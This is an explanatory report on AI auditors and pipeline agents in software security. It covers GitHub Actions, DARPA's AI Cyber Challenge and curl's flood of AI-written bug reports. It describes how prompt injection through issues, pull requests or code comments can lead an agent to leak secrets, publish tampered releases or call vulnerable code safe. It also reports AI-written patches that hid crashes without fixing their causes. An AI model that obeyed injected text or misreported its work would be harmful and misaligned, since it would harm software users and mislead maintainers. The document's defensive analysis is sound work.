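# AI systems as security auditors and as attack surfaces in software pipelines

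## Software pipelines and the two roles of AI systems in them

AI systems built on language models now do two kinds of work in software security. An AI auditor searches code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make a program do something its owners never intended. A pipeline agent runs inside the automated system that tests and releases software, where it may sort bug reports, comment on proposed changes or write changes itself. Both read text that strangers can write, and many hold passwords or keys while doing so. An attacker can therefore target the AI system itself and, through it, everyone who uses the software.

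Several of the best-documented attacks of this kind took place on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and in GitHub Actions, its automation service. Other services work similarly.

### From a pull request to a release

A small JavaScript library that reads dates out of text can serve as an invented example of an open-source project. Its code is kept in a repository, which stores the project's files and a record of every change. Anyone can read a public repository, but only collaborators, the people the owners have given write access, can change it. The collaborators who run the project are its maintainers. A user who finds a date that the library misreads can open an issue, which is a public report on the project's page, and normally needs only a GitHub account.

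To offer a fix, the same user makes a fork (a personal copy of the repository), edits the code there and opens a pull request to ask the maintainers to add the change to the original. GitHub's *About forks* recommends this route to people without write access. The pull request's title, description and code all come from a stranger. In February 2026 GitHub let projects limit pull requests to collaborators or turn them off, and in June it added a similar limit for issues. Both settings are optional, and a project that uses them loses bug reports and fixes from outsiders.

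Opening the pull request starts the pipeline, the automated jobs that build, test and publish the software whenever its code or its project page changes. Engineers call this CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. On GitHub, a workflow file lists the jobs and the events that start them, and each job runs its steps on a runner, usually a fresh virtual machine. A new issue can also start a job, such as one that adds a label. The workflow files are stored in the repository with the code, so anyone who can write to the repository can generally change the pipeline.

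For the date library, the first job builds the changed code and runs the tests, so a stranger's code runs on the project's runner. Under the rules in GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*, a maintainer may have to approve the run before it starts. GitHub also withholds the project's secrets (the passwords, keys and tokens stored for pipeline jobs) from jobs that a pull request from a fork triggers in the ordinary way.

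GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about who can create a secret. According to the page on secret types, only a repository's administrators can, but the guide to using secrets requires only write access if the repository belongs to an organisation. In its March 2026 security plans, GitHub promised that permission to contribute code would no longer include permission to manage credentials.

Every job receives one credential, an access token that lets it read files in the repository, post comments and, if the permissions allow, change the code. GitHub creates a new token for each job and confines it to that one repository. The token expires when the job ends, which on GitHub's own runners is after six hours at most. Whoever edits the workflow file can set the token's permissions, and GitHub advises granting only the access the job requires, in line with the principle of least privilege.

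Some jobs on pull requests need more access, such as a job that produces a report using a private store of packages. For these, GitHub offers a trigger that lets a stranger's pull request start a job that runs with the project's own token and secrets. If the job then fetches and runs the stranger's code, that code gets the same access. GitHub (2026) traced multiple supply-chain attacks to this mistake. In these attacks, attackers harm users by tampering with something the users' software depends on. Since June 2026, GitHub's standard tool for fetching code has blocked the most common versions of this mistake by default. Projects can opt out, and GitHub acknowledged that the change leaves other routes open.

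Once the tests pass and a maintainer merges the fix, later jobs run on code the project has accepted, and GitHub treats them as trusted. To save time, they load files that earlier jobs left in a shared cache, such as downloaded components. Until June 2026, some jobs that outsiders could start could also write to the main branch's cache. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), this gave an attacker a path from an untrusted job to the secrets of a trusted one. Such jobs can now only read that cache. Jobs that start on a schedule, or when a collaborator adds code, still have full access. In its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises against any caching in release jobs. So does npm, the registry from which developers download JavaScript packages.

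The new version of the date library goes to npm, which requires a publishing credential for each release. Whoever holds that credential can publish in the project's name. For years it was commonly a long-lived token, which a thief could use until somebody noticed and revoked it. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) scheduled the oldest type of token to be revoked in mid-November 2025. The replacement, trusted publishing, uses short-lived tokens that npm accepts only from a workflow the maintainers have named.

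Trusted publishing leaves few credentials to steal, but an attacker who takes over the named workflow can still publish through it. To address this, npm offers staged publishing, in which the job places the new version in a queue and a maintainer approves it using two-factor authentication. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), the maintainer cannot approve the version until a malware scan has finished. New configurations allow staging by default, and maintainers must enable direct publishing separately. Configurations from before 20 May 2026 kept direct publishing, so many older projects may have no human check before release unless their maintainers have added one.

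### Searching for vulnerabilities

A misread date is a bug. It becomes a vulnerability if someone can use it to do harm, for example by sending a date that crashes every server running the library. SQL injection is the standard example of a vulnerability. It occurs when a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, which lets a visitor who types the right characters read or alter the entire database. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

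Before language models, people searched for such flaws in three main ways. Human reviewers can consider what a piece of code is for and whether it does that safely, but they read slowly. Rule-based static analysis tools, such as CodeQL, the engine behind GitHub's code scanning, check code for patterns like "visitor text reaches a database command unfiltered" without running it. They can cover large amounts of code with little human effort, but they mostly find flaws that somebody has written a rule for. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. A crash is good evidence of a fault, but many vulnerabilities, such as a missing permission check, never cause one.

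An AI auditor works more like a human reviewer. OpenAI says its auditor, Aardvark, reads and analyses code and writes and runs tests, without relying on fuzzing. According to *Aardvark*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the system first reads the whole repository and writes a threat model, which describes what needs protecting and where an attacker might get in. It then checks new and past changes for code that looks unsafe. When it finds a possible flaw, such as a function that trusts a length the sender of a file can falsify, it tries to confirm the flaw by triggering it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Finally, it reports the flaw with an explanation and a proposed fix, which a person reviews.

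The sandbox test is the most useful step for telling a real finding from a guess, but it is not always available. OpenAI's later auditor, Codex Security, tests its findings only "where possible", and can test more directly when the user supplies an environment built for the project. Code that needs unusual hardware or a large live system may be impossible to test this way, in which case the report is based only on the model's reading of the code.

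Someone must then triage the reports by deciding whether each one is real and how severe it is, and finding someone to fix the real ones. A false positive is a reported vulnerability that is not real. Precision is the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real, and recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the tool reports. The two can differ widely. In an invented example, a program has 10,000 functions, of which 50 are vulnerable. The tool catches 90% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

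| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 90% of 50 | 45 |
| False reports | 5% of 9,950 | about 498 |
| Recall | 45 / 50 | 90% |
| Precision | 45 / 543 | about 8% |

This tool judges 95% of the functions correctly, but more than nine in ten of its reports are wrong because safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones by about 200 to 1. At half an hour per report, the maintainers would spend about 250 hours on safe code. Catching all 50 vulnerable functions would raise precision only to about 9%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 47%, which is why a working sandbox test is so useful. Controlled studies have measured the error rates of real tools, but they do not all define "false" the same way. A report may count as false because nobody managed to reproduce it or because the maintainers rejected it.

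### Why a pipeline agent can take orders from strangers

An ordinary pipeline job runs a fixed script, while a pipeline agent chooses its steps after reading the material it is given. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on such agents, treats this flexibility as the root of the security problem. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* that developers use these agents to sort issues, review pull requests, change code and help with releases. They catalogued 1,033 AI-assisted components for GitHub's pipelines and found two patterns of attack. A stranger's text can reach the agent's prompt and change what the agent does, or it can shape the agent's output, which a later script then uses. The second attack can work even if the agent has few tools of its own.

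Both are forms of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a model reads so that the model will treat it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named the technique in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which people directly trick a model into doing something that embarrasses its maker. Prompt injection typically harms the person or project the model is working for.

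The weakness comes from how developers give a model its task. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents this as F(p || d), with a bug-fixing agent as the example. F is the model, p is the developer's instruction to inspect a report and fix the problem, d is the report, and || means that the software joins the two texts end to end. The model receives a single string, and any marker a developer puts at the join is only more text in that string.

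In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that the defence against SQL injection does not carry over to language models. Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model uses all its input to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can train models to favour their own instructions, or mark outside text as data, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But he doubts that the problem will ever be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without authority can persuade it to use its own authority for them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise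 judges markers and written warnings useful but not a "hard security boundary". Filters are also limited because an attacker can keep rephrasing, and Willison regards a product that stops 95% of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security.

Models turn text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and use the same vector space for instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible in such a model unless something in the architecture enforces a separation between the two. A different design might escape the proof, but nobody has a settled one yet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, including the question of how to define that separation precisely. The proof also doesn't show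 how often attacks succeed against a good defence, which only experiments can determine.

### Three conditions for harm

A misled agent can do serious damage only if it has access or abilities to misuse. Willison named three ingredients of data theft: untrusted content, access to private data, and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widened the third to include the ability to make changes. This matters in a pipeline because an agent can do harm by publishing a bad release, without sending any data out. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of the three in one session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place.

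If the maintainers of the date library add an agent that labels new issues, it will read text from strangers, because anyone can open an issue. If the pipeline job that runs the agent also holds a publishing credential, the agent has access to something valuable, and a command line with a network connection lets it act on instructions in that text. In March 2026 GitHub stated that its hosted runners allowed unrestricted outbound traffic and that a firewall was six to nine months from public preview. OWASP warns against combining untrusted triggers with powerful credentials, and cites the real case of Cline, a coding assistant whose issue-sorting agent played a part in an unauthorised release.

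Removing any one condition breaks the attack. The maintainers could run the agent only on issues from collaborators, replace the credential with a token that can do almost nothing, or have the agent pick a label from a fixed list and let an ordinary script apply it. Replacing the credential looks easiest, since labelling an issue never required the power to publish. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that supports the same change: when a model reads a person's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An ordinary GitHub user cannot publish the date library, so an agent reading that user's issue should not be able to either.

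The count is easy to get wrong because jobs can share files. Before the June 2026 change to the cache, a job with no valuable secrets could leave files for a job that had them, so maintainers who checked each job separately could have missed the danger. Meta adds that a person may approve a request without looking, and that the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. The rule also leaves out what Meta classes as lower-consequence results, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. For an AI auditor, misinformation may be the result that matters most. An auditor with no credentials or network access can still read poisoned input, such as a comment saying the code is safe, and report a vulnerable function as safe.

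## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: finding and fixing planted vulnerabilities

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in copies of real open-source projects. Because they knew how many they had planted, they could directly measure recall, the share of vulnerabilities that an AI auditor finds. Nobody can do this for an ordinary program, because the total number of vulnerabilities is unknown.

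The competitors were cyber reasoning systems, automated programs that find vulnerabilities and write patches (code changes that fix them). Humans could not intervene once a round began. DARPA received nearly 40 systems for the semifinal and awarded seven finalists $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). The finalists then had a year to improve their systems before the results of the final in August 2025.

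### How the final worked

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the final, using the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. Several of these researchers were on the winning team, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped run the competition.

The scored round lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. Its system ran on an isolated network and could access little besides the models and the components needed to build the software. The scored challenges came from 24 projects in C and Java, including the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The projects ranged from about 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million. In 16 challenges the system searched a whole codebase, as a maintainer might before a release, and in the other 32 it examined one set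 of changes, as it would for a pull request.

People wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, basing them on past vulnerabilities without copying them, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. The organisers never added these flaws to the projects' public code, according to DARPA (2025). Eight of the challenges contained no planted flaw, so the systems could find only real ones there.

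To score points for finding a flaw, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program crash or visibly misbehave. The input had to go through a harness, a small test program that feeds data to one part of the project. The harnesses and build tools came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. A proof earned up to two points and a patch up to six. The patch had to stop every proof that any team had found for that flaw, and the project still had to pass its own tests. Teams could also earn one point for judging whether a static-analysis report was true, and up to seven for correctly linking a proof, a patch and a report about the same flaw. Most of these scores shrank as the deadline approached, by up to half.

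The organisers then multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. A team loses almost nothing at 90% accuracy and only about 6% of its score at 50%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers wanted to discourage spam without discouraging experiments. A maintainer would probably be less forgiving of a tool that was wrong half the time. The penalty is severe at low accuracy, and a tool with 8% precision, like the invented one in the previous section, would lose about 72% of its score.

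### Results, and why the published figures differ

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real vulnerabilities found | 1 | 18 at first count |

DARPA originally announced that the final had 70 planted vulnerabilities, and many reports still use that number. An editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the total to 63. The older percentages, 77% found and 61% patched, come from Carney's slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The corrected page mistakenly describes the 68% patch rate as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, when it is a share of all 63 (teams patched 80% of the 54 they found).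 It also mislabels the 63 vulnerabilities as "challenges".

Of the 53 challenges, 48 counted towards the score and the other five had no harness. Carney counts 28 repositories, while Zhang and colleagues count 24, leaving out four that appeared only in unscored challenges. *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), gives 55 challenges and 30 repositories. This difference remains unexplained but affects none of the main results.

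The 86% is the combined result of seven systems, so it overstates what any one of them could be expected to find. Kim and colleagues credit the winner, Atlantis, with 43 vulnerabilities, the most of any team. That count seems to include both planted and real vulnerabilities, since the fourth-placed team, which built FuzzingBrain, reports that six of its 28 were real. Every team found at least one real vulnerability, so Atlantis probably found no more than two-thirds of the planted ones.

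The systems clearly improved between the semifinal and the final, but the rise from 37% to 86% doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better language models, because other conditions also changed. The semifinal used only five projects, including the Linux kernel, ran the systems in a tightly restricted environment, and accepted a patch only from a system that had proved the flaw itself. By the final, the teams had more money and newer models, and had completed three practice rounds.

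Recall, the share of all vulnerabilities that were found, can't be calculated for real vulnerabilities because their total number is unknown. DARPA first counted 18 real vulnerabilities, six in C projects and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches, all for Java. The maintainers of one project had already found and fixed one of the 18. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct real vulnerabilities, 12 of them patched. Of the 15 in Java, 14 made the program run out of memory or exceed its limit on nested function calls. Such a flaw can let an attacker crash a service, but it is usually less serious than one that lets the attacker take control.

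DARPA also reported that the systems analysed 54 million lines of code at an average cost of about $152 per competition task. Carney's slides define a task as any successful submission, so proving, patching and linking a single flaw would count as three tasks. That definition doesn't fully explain the low average. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which implies some 2,360 successes at $152 each, but Zhang and colleagues count only about 590 submissions after excluding duplicates. The average probably includes many repeated proofs of the same flaws.

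Based on the spending figures that the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), published for all seven teams, the top six spent between about $900 and $2,700 on computing and models for each vulnerability they proved. These costs include patching but not the engineers' salaries or the year of preparation.

### What language models added to fuzzing

In three attempts, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities using standard fuzzers, without a language model. They ran the fuzzers on each harness known to lead to a planted flaw, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per run. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers had deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to find because they wanted to test patching and the handling of duplicates.

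The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models. Some of these flaws could be reached only with a correctly structured file, such as a PDF containing a particular kind of form. Others lay behind a compression or text-encoding step. A fuzzer's random changes rarely produce an input that gets through these steps, but a model that has read the code can often write one. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges built around a set of code changes, which indicated roughly where to look.

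All seven finalists ran fuzzers, and most used language models to produce better starting inputs for them, typically by having the model write a short program that generates the input. Five teams also built a second way to prove that a vulnerability existed. In most of these five systems, models and static-analysis tools first listed suspicious code and discarded the least likely candidates, and then a model tried to write an input that would trigger each remaining suspected flaw. When the model failed, its attempts could still go to the fuzzers, which sometimes turned a close attempt into an input that crashed the program.

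The teams relied on models to very different degrees. FuzzingBrain did little fuzzing beyond the basics and wrote 23 separate strategies for its models. The team 42-b3yond-6ug used models only in supporting roles for discovery. It spent about $1,100 on them in the final, compared with Atlantis's $29,400, but still proved 41 vulnerabilities, two fewer than the winner. A well-run fuzzer remained very hard to beat, at least for finding memory errors in C.

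Fuzzers cannot write code, so all seven systems used language models to write patches, in roughly the same loop. The model reads the crash report and the surrounding code and proposes a change. The system then rebuilds the project and reruns the input that caused the crash, and most systems also run the project's tests. If anything fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

### One system at work

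RoboDuck, which took third place, relied on language models more than most entries did. Its makers at the security company Theori published records of its practice runs. In one round, the organisers hid a backdoor in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, and scrambled the code to make it hard to understand. The backdoor would have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

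RoboDuck first collected possible bugs from several sources. Language models read the code in pieces, while Infer, a conventional static-analysis tool, looked for operations it could not prove safe. According to Theori (2025), around 99.9% of Infer's reports in this set-up were false positives. The models also produced many false reports, but one of them flagged the backdoor and correctly described what it did.

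Next, a model judged whether each report was likely or unlikely to be real, and the system turned the model's confidence into a score between 0 and 1. This cost about a tenth of a cent per report. Only the top fifth went on to an agent that could browse the code, at about 50 cents each, and a spending cap could further reduce the number of reports analysed. For 10,000 reports, the scoring would cost about $10 and the analysis of the best 2,000 about $1,000, compared with $5,000 for analysing them all. However, the system never looks closely at a real bug with a low score.

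According to Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025), scoring the backdoor cost less than half a cent, and it received the highest possible score. The second agent then spent about 80 cents tracing how data from a harness could reach the backdoor, and wrote a fuller report. Three more agents tried in parallel to build an input that would trigger it. Each could run its attempts, have another agent diagnose the failures and adjust the input. As soon as one crashed the program, RoboDuck saved the input as its proof and stopped the other two.

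RoboDuck normally starts on a patch before it has a proof of the vulnerability, because points decrease over time. These early patches can be wrong. For a real flaw in the database engine SQLite, the system wrote a patch, then obtained a proof and found that the patch did not fully work. It would have had no good way to discover the mistake without the proof, which it then used as a test when it started again.

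### Proof as a filter

Anyone can rerun a proof, so checking it doesn't depend on the opinion of the model that wrote the report. All 43 of Atlantis's counted proofs worked when the organisers ran them, but only 62% of Theori's proofs were accurate.

The filter also discards real vulnerabilities. During testing, Theori's system spotted a real arithmetic error in FreeRDP several times but rarely triggered it. One successful attempt took 40 minutes and cost $4.25. In the final, one planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded valid proofs. Three teams therefore allowed some patches without a proof, usually late in the challenge and in small numbers to limit the penalty for mistakes.

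The 86% is also limited to flaws that a harness could reach and an automated check could detect, because the organisers planted no others. These included more than memory errors, since the checks for Java could also catch some dangerous file and network operations. But the automated checks may not detect a missing permission check. The competition therefore provides little evidence about recall for vulnerabilities of that kind, or for projects that nobody has prepared for fuzzing.

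### Why Atlantis won

Atlantis finished with 392.8 points, far ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability explains much of this lead. The round had seven phases. Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, stopped working after the third and Theori's after the fourth, while Atlantis kept scoring to the end. A plain fuzzer could find many of the later flaws, so a system mainly needed to still be running. By their estimate, a reliable system using only basic methods would have finished in the top three.

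Most of the breakdowns had ordinary causes. Lacrosse, which came last, produced over 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before running out of resources. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission software left it with almost no points for patches, despite its 41 discoveries. Wireshark's build produced more than 20 gigabytes of harnesses, which filled some machines' disks or memory. Atlantis failed on every challenge from the Java project Apache POI. Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) recounts that in an earlier practice round, Buttercup crashed after only three of 18 challenges because of a filename's length.

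Trail of Bits finished second because its submissions were more accurate than Theori's. Theori was ahead before penalties but lost 16.3 points for incorrect submissions, the most of any team. Fewer than a third of Theori's counted patches were accurate, compared with 79% for Trail of Bits and 84% for Atlantis.

Wrong patches are a harder problem than crashes because they can pass every automatic check. Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents, both using a model from February 2025, a working proof for each planted flaw. Human reviewers rejected 20 of one agent's 53 patches and 26 of the other's 57, although all of them had passed the build, the proof and the project's tests. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without removing its cause. One stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, which no test covered. Newer models may do better, but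 a maintainer would still have to read and understand each patch before accepting it.

### Reports to real projects

The organisers did not send the projects the raw results on real vulnerabilities from the final. The security firm Ada Logics first reproduced each candidate, according to Woeste in *Hack to the Future*, an account by the non-profit OSTIF. Ada Logics confirmed 27, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25.

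Even so, not all 27 were useful to the projects. Some had already been fixed, and OSS-Fuzz had already found another. Others fell outside what the project considers a security problem. Apache POI, for instance, tells its users to expect any type of error when they process a document, so an input that only causes an error is not a vulnerability by its rules. A working proof shows that the program fails, but not whether the project counts that failure as a vulnerability. Woeste suggests that future systems should check a project's documentation before reporting.

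After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to find and fix vulnerabilities in important software, with up to $200,000 for each team and $10,000 per project. When this bounty ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA had paid out $830,000. The systems first needed changes so that they could write reports for people rather than for a scoring program, and handle a wider range of inputs than in the competition.

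Some teams published figures on how many of their own reports maintainers accepted in the same period, which the total of 83 does not show. By February 2026 FuzzingBrain had reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 (69%) and fixed 36. The team puts its false-positive rate below 5%, based on its own checks of each crash. That is compatible with the 69% confirmation rate if many of the other 19 reports were still waiting for an answer. Some projects fixed the bugs within days, while BlueZ, which provides Bluetooth for Linux, had not yet fixed any of the five reported to it. Woeste gives a similar result for Team Atlanta's later work, with maintainers having fixed nine of 25 vulnerabilities and confirmed another eight.

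These rates are good, but they come from experts who chose their targets and checked their findings carefully. Companies that run critical infrastructure were slower to take an interest. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them and that red tape was the biggest obstacle.

### What the competition left out

The organisers of the final had agreed to check whether submissions were correct, using both software and staff. Open-source maintainers, by contrast, have to triage reports from strangers, often without pay. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) estimates that evaluating a single report can take hours or days, a burden familiar to curl's maintainers. The closest task to triage in the final was judging static-analysis reports. There were only 13, eight true and five false. The best team judged ten correctly, and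 Atlantis wrongly accepted two of the false ones.

The systems also worked in a fairly safe environment. The organisers disguised some backdoors and sent out false reports, but they did not design the challenges to test resistance to prompt injection. The isolated network kept outsiders away, and the systems could not publish a real project's software. A high score is therefore no evidence that a system would be safe in a public project's pipeline. Zhang and colleagues suggest a future contest in which systems attack each other's patches, which would test the quality of the patches but not the systems' resistance to prompt injection.

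The competition also did not require anyone to maintain the patches or the systems that wrote them. In practice, a maintainer who accepts a patch may need to support it for years, and the system that wrote it may need the same long-term support. The finalists published their code, but most of it was built for large cloud budgets and the competition's own infrastructure. Trail of Bits released a separate version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation took in OSS-CRS, a project that grew out of the competition, with the aim of making such systems usable elsewhere (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*).

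## curl: AI-written vulnerability reports and the end of a bug bounty

The data-transfer tool curl, one of the projects in the AI Cyber Challenge, relies on a few maintainers to check the vulnerability reports it receives. Manufacturers build its library, libcurl, into phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, and the project estimates that there are about thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, works on it full time, but many of his colleagues have only a few hours a week. The project aims to publish every vulnerability report after handling it, including the wrong ones, so there is an unusually full record of how AI changed them.

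### The bounty and the invented reports

For about seven years, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes for many organisations. By Stenberg's count, the bounty uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 per vulnerability.

The confirmation rate, the share of reports that the maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities, used to be above 15% but fell below 5% in 2025. Many of the new reports came from people who had relied on a language model without checking its output. These reports, which Stenberg called "AI slop", used long, confident technical prose to describe flaws that did not exist.

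In a 2025 post, Stenberg wrote that refuting each such report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours apiece, and that eight had come in the previous week. One bad report could use up all the time of a volunteer with three hours a week to give. Even at the low end, with three people spending half an hour each on a report, the project would need about 10 hours of checking for every real vulnerability if 15% of reports were confirmed, and about 30 hours if 5% were.

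Senders had a financial incentive to submit reports even if they were probably wrong. With an average reward of $1,150, a report with a 1% chance of being right has an expected value of $11.50. That is too little for a day spent writing a plausible report by hand, but a model can write one in minutes. Some senders may have believed the model's output. But according to the project's documentation, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith.

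curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time. The move lasted a month. GitHub sent the full text of each confidential report by email, and the maintainers could neither publish rejected reports nor label the slop, as Stenberg explains in *curl security moves again* (2026). On 1 March they went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. By then the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", although Stenberg could not tell whether the senders had lost interest or just hadn't found the new address.

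### Useful findings in the same months

While the slop was at its worst, curl also began to receive AI-assisted reports that were correct. The first came from Google's Big Sleep team on 11 August 2025 and led to a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of them found with ZeroPath, a commercial AI code scanner. According to *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025), the maintainers made about 50 fixes from that list. Much of the rest was too minor to act on, and remarkably little was plain wrong. Rogers later sent two more lists, of 47 and 158 entries. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own AI auditor, sent about 20 suspected issues and a separate report of a real vulnerability.

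This surprised the maintainers, who already ran half a dozen conventional analysers and had fuzzed the code for years. Stenberg's main explanation is that the AI tools read the source code without building it, so they could cover more of it. A conventional analyser needs a working build, and developers can build curl with so many combinations of operating system and supporting library that nobody can check them all. The AI tools could also compare the code with the comment above it, the rules of the network protocol it implemented, or the correct way to call another library. One tool found a memory leak that had gone unnoticed for over a decade. Stenberg also noticed that a tool that relies on comments can report a false problem when a comment is out of date.

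These reports came from broadly the same technology as the slop, so the difference probably lay in the people and the set-up around it. Rogers and Fort knew the field, used purpose-built tools, and sent the maintainers lists of suspected faults to consider. Their success rates aren't directly comparable with the bounty's, because about a quarter of Rogers's first list led to a fix of some kind, whereas the bounty's figure of under 5% counts only vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had together prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl by May 2026, of which "probably a dozen or more" (roughly one in 20) concerned confirmed vulnerabilities.

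AISLE counts five curl CVEs from its own work in the months before the bounty closed. So AI tools were already finding real flaws in curl's code when the project ended its payments, and the project kept using those tools.

### The turn in spring 2026

Stenberg dates the change to March 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he wrote that slop was no longer a problem, the confirmation rate had returned to 15 or 16%, and reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. Twice as many reports at three times the confirmation rate means about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix.

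The other reports had improved as well. The project received seven reports in one week in April, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 11 April 2026. One was a vulnerability, and the others mostly pointed to ordinary bugs or unclear parts of curl's documentation.

When someone asked online what the project had done to bring this about, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The tools had improved. In October 2025 he had found GitHub Copilot's comments on pull requests "mostly underwhelming", but by May 2026 the project was using Copilot and a second AI reviewer alongside its human reviewers. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

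But curl had stopped paying for reports a month earlier. March was very different at Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, where submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its own bounty in April for the same reason. Bugcrowd's users had access to better tools too, so the tools cannot fully explain why the slop ended at curl. Ending the bounty cannot fully explain it either, since that gave nobody a reason to send more accurate reports. Most likely, the people who had been guessing for money left, while better tools brought in accurate reports from others. But Bugcrowd's clients differ from curl in many ways, and no one has tested the two causes separately.

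The maintainers soon found accurate reports harder to handle than invented ones. Once they confirm a vulnerability, they have to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and keep in touch with the person who found it. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg wrote that the project was receiving more than one report a day in late May, four to five times the 2024 rate. Halfway through a release cycle, a record 12 vulnerabilities were already awaiting publication, and in an email of 12 June Stenberg said there were 18. He was spending almost all his working time on the queue, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

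Almost all of the reports now involved AI. They had also become very long, and many ran to hundreds of repetitive lines. But they often included a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job.

### A month without reports, then a public queue

In June, Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July. The maintainers closed the HackerOne form, ignored the security email address and moved the next release back by two weeks. Customers with paid support contracts kept their normal service. Anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until 3 August.

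The project also assigns its own CVE numbers, and the rules for organisations that do so require an answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. Stenberg was told this before the pause but went ahead because he judged the risk to be small. No such vulnerability came up. *What the bliss taught us* (2026), his account of the month, mentions a single report, sent to his private address, which he ignored. The maintainers spent the time on new features, old pull requests and holidays. He thought it unlikely that attackers had gained anything from the delay, though this was still unknown.

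At one report a day, about 30 should have built up by the time the form reopened. The first arrived within half an hour, but Stenberg wrote in an email of 8 August that only seven came in the first week, about the normal rate. One of them was a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg is also on other security teams and saw no slowdown there, so some people may have looked at other projects in July. The pause gave curl's maintainers a rest, but it may have moved some of the work to other maintainers.

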